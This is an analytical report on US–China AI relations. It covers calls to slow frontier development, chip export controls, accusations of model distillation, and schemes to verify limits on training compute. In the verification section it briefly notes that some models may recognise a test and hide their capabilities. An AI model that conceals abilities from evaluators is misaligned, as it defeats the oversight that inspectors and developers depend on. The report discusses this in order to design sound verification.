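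American companies have since slowed down a little without waiting for China. ABC News reported that Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and that OpenAI scaled back its development. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea of pacing, but OhmyNews noted that neither publicly endorsed Amodei's measures against China.

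By November, Amodei was asking for laws, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Sarah Heck, his head of public policy, had told an audience in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." A Chinese official who believed that would conclude that China has to catch up before it can be careful.

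### What Chinese leaders say

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 was the first time he is known to have described loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Arcesati in the DigiChina forum. At a closed Politburo session in January, he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general. In Shanghai he also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models as well as how people use them. Arcesati was cautious about reading too much into this. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal had published an essay that appeared to treat human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

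The article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appeared on 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, and didn't mention the calls for a slowdown. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), his main concern was "hostile forces" waging "cognitive warfare" with deepfakes and automated accounts. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists others, including cyberattacks, foreign spying, leaks by Chinese users of foreign AI, and technology restrictions. Chen recommended a national platform to monitor AI risks, specific AI laws, and more research on chips and software.

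Almost all of these dangers come from people. In the detailed accounts, Chen worries about enemies who use AI rather than about AI that nobody controls, although the Los Angeles Times described the article as a warning about "runaway" AI. An American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing viewed the talks in terms of rivalry and would never trade political security for an international safety agreement.

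China's Foreign Ministry responded twice to the American calls for a slowdown. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said, more mildly, that safeguards must be strengthened promptly to keep AI from getting out of control, but that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

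Guo rejected the American proposal but never said that AI should not slow down. OhmyNews concluded that China objected to an American company deciding how fast AI may advance. Beijing had good reason to object to Amodei's terms. A slowdown that lasts only as long as America's lead, combined with chip controls, would leave China no chance to get ahead.

Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally on its own companies, Boston 25 News reported. The account wants America to go first, while Amodei wants China held back as America slows. Both are reasonable demands from people who fear being the only ones to slow down.

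### Is China racing towards superintelligence or wide adoption?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the "AI Plus" programme of 2025, which aims to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Chen's article, which Cowhig translates, calls for an "application-oriented approach". By Chen's count, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026.

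Chinese companies are also winning users abroad. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many models. According to its data, cited by OhmyNews, Chinese models processed about 57 trillion of the service's 115 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the week to 6 September, and had led American models for 19 weeks. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the figures fit a strategy of offering cheap, widely available models. Schaefer argued in the DigiChina forum that this gives China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology.

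Other evidence suggests that China wants to compete at the frontier. China's latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants a "systemic leap" in China's capabilities. American officials have also found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or copy the best American models. The Los Angeles Times, which reported this, inferred that China ultimately wants similar capabilities, whatever its diplomats say about adoption.

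None of this shows that Beijing is aiming for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A government that wanted only better factories and more exports would still want models close to the best. The modest size of China's largest training runs doesn't show Beijing's goal either, since a chip shortage would limit them whatever that goal was.

Whether China is racing for superintelligence may also matter less than the dispute implies. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind American ones, they will reach dangerous abilities soon after them, even if nobody in Beijing has decided to race. China's intentions would matter more if American companies stopped. It might then be content with the models it had if it mainly wanted to put AI to use, but it would use the time to overtake if it wanted to lead.

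### Is China's safety language sincere?

For years, Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, has collected their statements. In 2023 China's UN ambassador compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button". He spoke well before Chinese models came close to the frontier, and three years before the American debate of 2026. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against reckless competition between countries.

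Remler accepts that the party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely and that official documents were mentioning loss of control more often.

China's expressions of concern about AI risk may be tactical, since the trailing country benefits most if the leader slows down. Lu suggested in the DigiChina forum that showing concern also helps China claim global leadership and appeal to countries where it hopes to sell AI, though she left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Chen's article ends its discussion of security with an attack on "hegemonism and technological barriers". China's binding domestic rules also still contain little about dangerous capabilities.

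These readings are compatible, since a government can fear losing control of AI and also use that fear to argue against chip controls. But a country planning to race would say the same things, because in the game above a racer always does better if the other side holds back. American officials therefore can't tell from speeches by Xi or Guo whether China plans to race.

Beijing could show that its concern about AI risk is not purely tactical by requiring Chinese companies to test their models for hacking and self-copying, and by keeping a strong model off the domestic market if it failed. A purely tactical government would not want to give up that model. China's draft ban on such systems falls short because it covers only exports. Chinese officials can judge Washington by the same standard, since the developers' September accord is voluntary and the president calls the danger a hoax.

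## Chip controls, model copying and mutual accusations

Beijing also judges American intentions by US chip policy. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who asks China to cooperate on safety in the AI dialogue, is therefore also responsible for a policy that one Atlantic Council analyst thinks upsets Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan.

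### What the controls restrict

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the controls aim to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

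According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence until November 2026 to ship advanced chips to any of about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply the chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
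| October 2023 | More types of chip and equipment; licences for more countries, to stop resale to China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

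Several of these changes closed gaps in earlier rules. The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China powerful chips with slower connections. In 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on processing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

Trump then loosened the controls, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip could slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. The January rule required an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and the government collected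 a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Sales to China couldn't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists these conditions and reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could avoid many of the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that it couldn't import. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had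 worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's peak speed. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to match the computing that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for research or a small model, but not enough to train a competitive model quickly.

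Several details make the rule harder to avoid. BIS combines the capacity of data centres that share work and looks at who ultimately owns each customer. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier must resolve the matter before selling. The rule also covers chips already in place, and existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so their deadline is in mid-February 2027.

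Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because Washington considers those countries likely routes for diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they report monthly.

There are two large exceptions. Chinese companies may rent chips to run systems that recommend products or videos, and they may still rent data centres inside the United States (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). The second exception presumably exists because American authorities can monitor data centres much more easily at home.

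The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power.

### Chip output, smuggling and unsold H200s

China's output of advanced chips is growing fast from a low base. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to United Daily News, citing the Wall Street Journal. Half of them would be from its newest line, the Ascend 950. Chinese chipmakers want to raise production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

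Nvidia's best chip still has about four times the computing power of Huawei's. China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the smallest circuits, and analysts think it will need at least ten years to build equivalents. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

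DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese AI chips are two years behind American ones and that the only real problem is making enough of them. He expects that shortage to ease in about five years.

Smuggling continues because the reward is large. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Both prices are from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relays a Reuters report. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress had forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and chips rented abroad nearly a third. If BIS enforces the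 rule well, renting will fall, but demand for smuggled chips may rise.

China's treatment of the H200 is the most puzzling evidence. Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. But the grey-market prices show that Chinese companies badly want the chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the controls, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

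In November, the Chinese government was withholding approval for large imports of the H200, which left about 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong, although several big companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 13% of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China can use, and more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

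Pride may have played a part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology, and senior Chinese officials took this as an insult. Regulators privately asked companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly called large AI users traitors if they refused domestic chips.

On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive a week earlier, after revelations about his personal life, including a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He was back in the job by 23 November, so the policy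 may change again. Trump has also suggested that Nvidia could start selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when better chips will have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### China's reply in minerals

China's main means of retaliation is its control of materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, antimony and germanium to the United States in response to Biden's new chip controls.

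China suspended that ban after the Busan meeting in 2025. The United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on the list (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). An unwritten bargain followed, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals. Both sides complained about it. In early November 2026, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that shipments of rare earth magnets were too small and too slow.

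China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension by two months, although exports to the American military are still banned, according to VOA. Beijing evidently valued the truce more than immediate retaliation. The short extension also lets it threaten to restore the ban in January, when the tariff truce runs out.

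### Why distillation is hard to identify

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains a second model to respond similarly. The second model can gain abilities that cost the original model's developer much more to create. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A request made for distillation can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer. Software companies and researchers comparing models also send thousands of coding tasks and keep the results. Distillation differs in what the customer later does with the answers. The provider can't see that, so it has to look for patterns across many accounts.

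Anthropic's accusations from February 2026 show how hard it is to tell model copying from ordinary use. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so the case depends on evidence that the accounts were working together.

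Mistakes are therefore likely, and they could harm honest users. The American government recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make copying less useful. A legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why.

### The September accusations and China's defence

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that the companies gained access through resellers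 that hide the customer's identity and in breach of the providers' terms of use.

The advisory is more detailed than earlier accusations, but some of its claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June 2026 before the government forced its withdrawal. It returned at the start of July, the same month Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could have added Fable 5 data late in training, but most of K3's capabilities can't have come from it.

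Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use. It accused Washington of "double standards" and seeking a monopoly, and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)).

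The charge of double standards has some merit. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). But China's defence doesn't address the fake accounts, because a company can use a common technique and still get its material dishonestly.

Anthropic also argues, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that distillation is a safety problem because copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. That is plausible, but a developer can also leave out safeguards when training a model from scratch, and users can remove them from any open-weight model. A rule requiring safeguards or pre-release testing would address the danger more directly than a ban on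 copying.

### Cyber accusations in both directions

Each government also accuses the other side of hacking with AI. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a report on operations it had shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They included cyberattacks, state surveillance and weapons work, and some had ties to China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were already using them. He argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

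Three days after Anthropic's report, Chen Yixin warned that attackers could use American models against China's infrastructure. Chinese officials have also publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's products, which gives companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

These accusations often treat a model's country of origin as evidence of who used it, but the Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 used both DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both countries could benefit from sharing signs of such attacks, as the scientists in London proposed. Officials will find this harder to arrange if they have just accused the other government of complicity.

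### How the disputes affect safety talks

The disputes take up the time of Bessent and He, who handle both trade and AI. Unlike the safety talks, the trade truce has a deadline. After the November rule, Bloomberg suggested that the hardware dispute could affect the coming AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. There is no public record of the session planned for 27 November, but there is also no evidence that the chip rule is the reason.

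Chip controls also make safety proposals look like attempts at containment. The December 2024 controls were aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. If Washington now proposed a cap on training compute, Beijing could reasonably suspect the same purpose. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, called the November rule part of a policy of "technological containment". Americans have a similar suspicion of Chinese safety proposals, which may include a request for chips because China's own safety framework lists export controls as an AI risk.

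Technical exchange suffers most. Testers send a model thousands of difficult tasks and study the answers to find out whether it can hack or deceive. Distillation works the same way, so if a Chinese laboratory ran such tests on Claude, Anthropic might take it for a distiller and block it. The agencies report that Chinese companies try to extract models' written reasoning, which gives American developers a reason to hide it, but safety researchers use that reasoning to look for signs of deception. The advisory also calls for sharing information among American companies and allies, and an employee who discussed test methods with a Chinese counterpart could appear to be helping a company the FBI has named.

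So far, though, the two leaders have kept these disputes mostly separate from AI safety. Chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in the Chinese readout, according to Head Topics, and Xi still called for coordination on AI risks three days after the new rule. This suggests chip controls are more likely to keep the talks shallow than to end them.

### Do the controls help or hinder coordination?

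Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to make their models safe and gives American diplomats something to bargain with. A large lead depends on chips, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. McGuire advises negotiating limits only after convincing China that it can't win, which depends on keeping such a lead. Controlled chips may also later help inspectors check compliance with a limit.

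Opponents reply that China has little reason to accept joint limits with a country that is already restricting it, and that controls push it to build an industry that Washington can't influence. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to stop relying on American chips within two to three years and that the November rule has accelerated this. Investors seemed to expect the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the announcement, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell by more than 6%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%.

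The H200 episode is evidence against part of the opponents' case. When Washington loosened the controls, Beijing kept most of the chips out and continued to support Huawei. China's drive for independence therefore doesn't depend on the latest American rule, and further loosening probably wouldn't stop it. Opponents can answer that China had already learned from years of controls not to rely on American supplies. That may be true, but it is more an argument against having started the controls in 2022 than for ending them now. Controls on equipment also reduce China's ability to become independent, though they increase its desire to. For the next few years, the shortage of manufacturing capacity appears to matter more than the added desire.

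The claim about bargaining power has a different weakness: Washington hasn't used the controls to bargain over safety. In 2025, it traded relief from one restriction for minerals. Greer said the AI session in September 2026 didn't cover export controls, and Trump's suggestion about Blackwell sales came with no reported safety condition. If the United States uses its leverage to get magnets and soybeans, it can't use the same leverage to get a limit on dangerous models. The argument about time has a similar weakness, because a lead makes AI safer only if American companies use it to slow down or test more.

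The record doesn't settle how chip controls affect cooperation. China made the nuclear pledge in 2024 and agreed to the incident channel in 2026 while the controls were in force, so the controls don't rule out narrow agreements. But neither agreement would have required China to give up much. The 28-month break in official talks coincided with a trade war and a change of US president, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls.

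The November rule offers a better test, provided BIS enforces it. If the controls buy time, Chinese developers should train fewer large models after mid-February and fall further behind American models than the recent average of seven months. If the lag stays the same, distillation, smuggling or better methods are making up for the missing chips. If the controls bring bargaining power, Beijing should offer something on safety in return for relief, such as mandatory tests for hacking ability. If Beijing instead suspends the AI dialogue, citing the chip rule, but continues trade talks, that would be strong evidence for the opponents. The end of the tariff truce on 10 January complicates the test, because a breakdown over tariffs could stop the AI talks too.

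## How a limit on AI development could be verified

Some American officials doubt that anyone could verify an AI agreement with China, and for now they are right about limits on AI development. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. The difficulty depends largely on what an agreement limits and how low the limit is.

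### What outsiders can observe

An agreement could limit the compute that developers use for training, the abilities of their models, or the ways people deploy them. Outsiders can partly observe compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity, but they can't easily tell what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one and differs at most in the code and data.

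Inspectors have to test a model itself to check its abilities. A developer could show them a weaker one, and some models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. Deployment is partly visible, since anyone can question a public chatbot. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a government could use a model in secret for hacking or disinformation, and that a company could fake the answers if it recognised the inspectors' questions. Once a dangerous model exists, people can copy it without being detected and run it on consumer hardware.

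Most verification proposals therefore concentrate on compute. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The resulting model complies with the rules.
- The developer didn't also use its declared chips for something else.
- It has no undeclared chips.

A party that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so a verification scheme that does three checks well and one badly is inadequate.

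### The arithmetic of a compute limit

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a run that reaches a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time requires about 320,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 450 megawatts (MW).

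| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 110 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |

By the same arithmetic, Huawei's Horinger site, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need nearly a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only five weeks to reach 10²⁶. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore affect a few very large projects. A 90-day run reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than 1% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China can use, and a developer evading the limit could spread the work over a year and use a quarter as many chips.

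Better algorithms and newer chips weaken both limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient and chips twice as fast, an ability that once took 320,000 chips would take about 53,000. A similar drop has already occurred between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which are nearly equal in ability. On Epoch AI's compute estimates, a 90-day training run would have needed roughly 21,000 chips and 30 MW for GPT-5, but only 1,900 chips and 2.6 MW for Kimi K2.5. Distillation may explain some of the difference, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller site.

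Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction makes it apply to more sites and developers. Baker and colleagues conclude that countries probably can't use compute limits to hold back a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Countries could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, though this would have considerable downsides.

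### Counting chips

A chip inventory begins with each country declaring the serial number, owner and location of its AI chips. Inspectors then check a random sample.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips, provided the country has declared all of them. If China declared all 4.6 million of its H100-equivalents and someone used 320,000 of them for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, about 7% of the chips would have been involved. A random sample of 32 would then have about a 90% chance of including at least one of those chips. For the same chance of detection, inspectors would need to check about 330 chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and 3,300 for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. This assumes that each chip keeps a reliable record of its work, which today's chips don't.

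Shavit did a similar calculation for the whole world. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year to catch a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within a month of its end. One inspector might check 1,000 a year, so the job would take about 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

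Undeclared chips are a bigger problem than the size of the sample. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could support three training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, or 31 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

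Smuggled chips, about a fifth of China's supply, would come to some 900,000 H100-equivalents. An honest Chinese declaration of chips would have to include them and would expose their owners to American penalties, so Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty to get a complete list.

New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible to follow them from the factory to the data centre because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. However, China would have to let monitors into the factories that make Huawei's chips, and the paper doesn't address how two rivals would check each other's tracking.

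Inspectors would then want to confirm that the chips had not been moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes two methods that nobody yet uses for this. In one, a server at a known location sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. Developing the software would cost less than $1 million, and running the servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year. Someone trying to cheat could delay the replies to obscure a chip's location, use unusually fast lines to make it seem closer, or hack the server. The check also doesn't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

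Nvidia is developing a way to check the location of its chips using its own servers. A bill requiring location checks on exported chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products and would be unlikely to accept a treaty that relied on the company's servers. They might be more willing to accept servers run by a neutral operator.

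The other method is to select chips at random and require their owners to deliver each one to a nearby office within a day or two, which would be hard if the chip were in another country. An owner could move the serial number to a different chip or send a replica, so staff would need training to spot fakes. Data centres could probably cope with the disruption, since they already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year.

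### Finding hidden data centres

Satellite pictures and electricity records can reveal sites that a country left off its list. Satellites need no permission, and governments can use them today. They mainly look for cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume about one kilowatt per chip, give these examples:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it could pass for |
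|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very little else of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | A 12-metre container |

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of what satellites can detect depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

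A 45 MW site for a 10²⁶ run should therefore be visible. But a cheater could split the run across ten sites of 4.5 MW, each below the range in which Clymer's program worked. A 10²⁷ run split the same way would need a hundred such sites. Training across many sites has usually been less efficient than training at one, but Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which the efficiency loss is minimal.

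A government could also bury a large site or disguise it as a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. That range includes both the 32,000 chips needed to reach the lower limit in 90 days and the 79,000 needed to reach the higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so even the higher limit is only relatively safe from secret violation by a determined government.

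Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. A cheating government could also tell its power companies to alter the records.

### Visiting declared sites

Before an inspection, the operator declares its floor plan, its chips and their serial numbers. Inspectors then count the racks and check a sample. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now but points out that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

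Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors would have detected the replicas if they had switched on a sample of the machines and checked each chip's identity cryptographically.

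Cameras could monitor the racks between inspections, as the IAEA's cameras do for nuclear material. AI can now generate fake live video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining cameras with laser scanners that detect movement. Neither the cameras nor the scanners would show what the chips are computing.

### Training records that inspectors can re-check

Shavit's proposal addresses that gap in four steps:

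1. At random moments, each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and calculates a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that data.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the model.
3. An inspector picks a chip, reads its hashes and asks for the record that explains them.
4. The inspector repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that the results roughly match.

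Copies of the model have to be made at random times during training, or the developer could load a harmless model just before each one. Inspectors repeat only short stretches of the training run, to avoid paying for the whole run again. An authentic training record would show how much compute the developer used and whether the data included, for example, code for cyberattacks. Inspectors could also test the finished model.

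The most promising way to cheat is to invent a false training record that leads to the same result. Researchers have done this against earlier versions of the method, and nobody has found a version that is provably secure. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before training begins, and by keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does. A developer might also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent that, the rules could require every run to start from random values that inspectors can reproduce.

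Many AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit offered no simple way to tell that work apart from training. Unless someone finds one, some chips would need an exemption, which a cheat could exploit.

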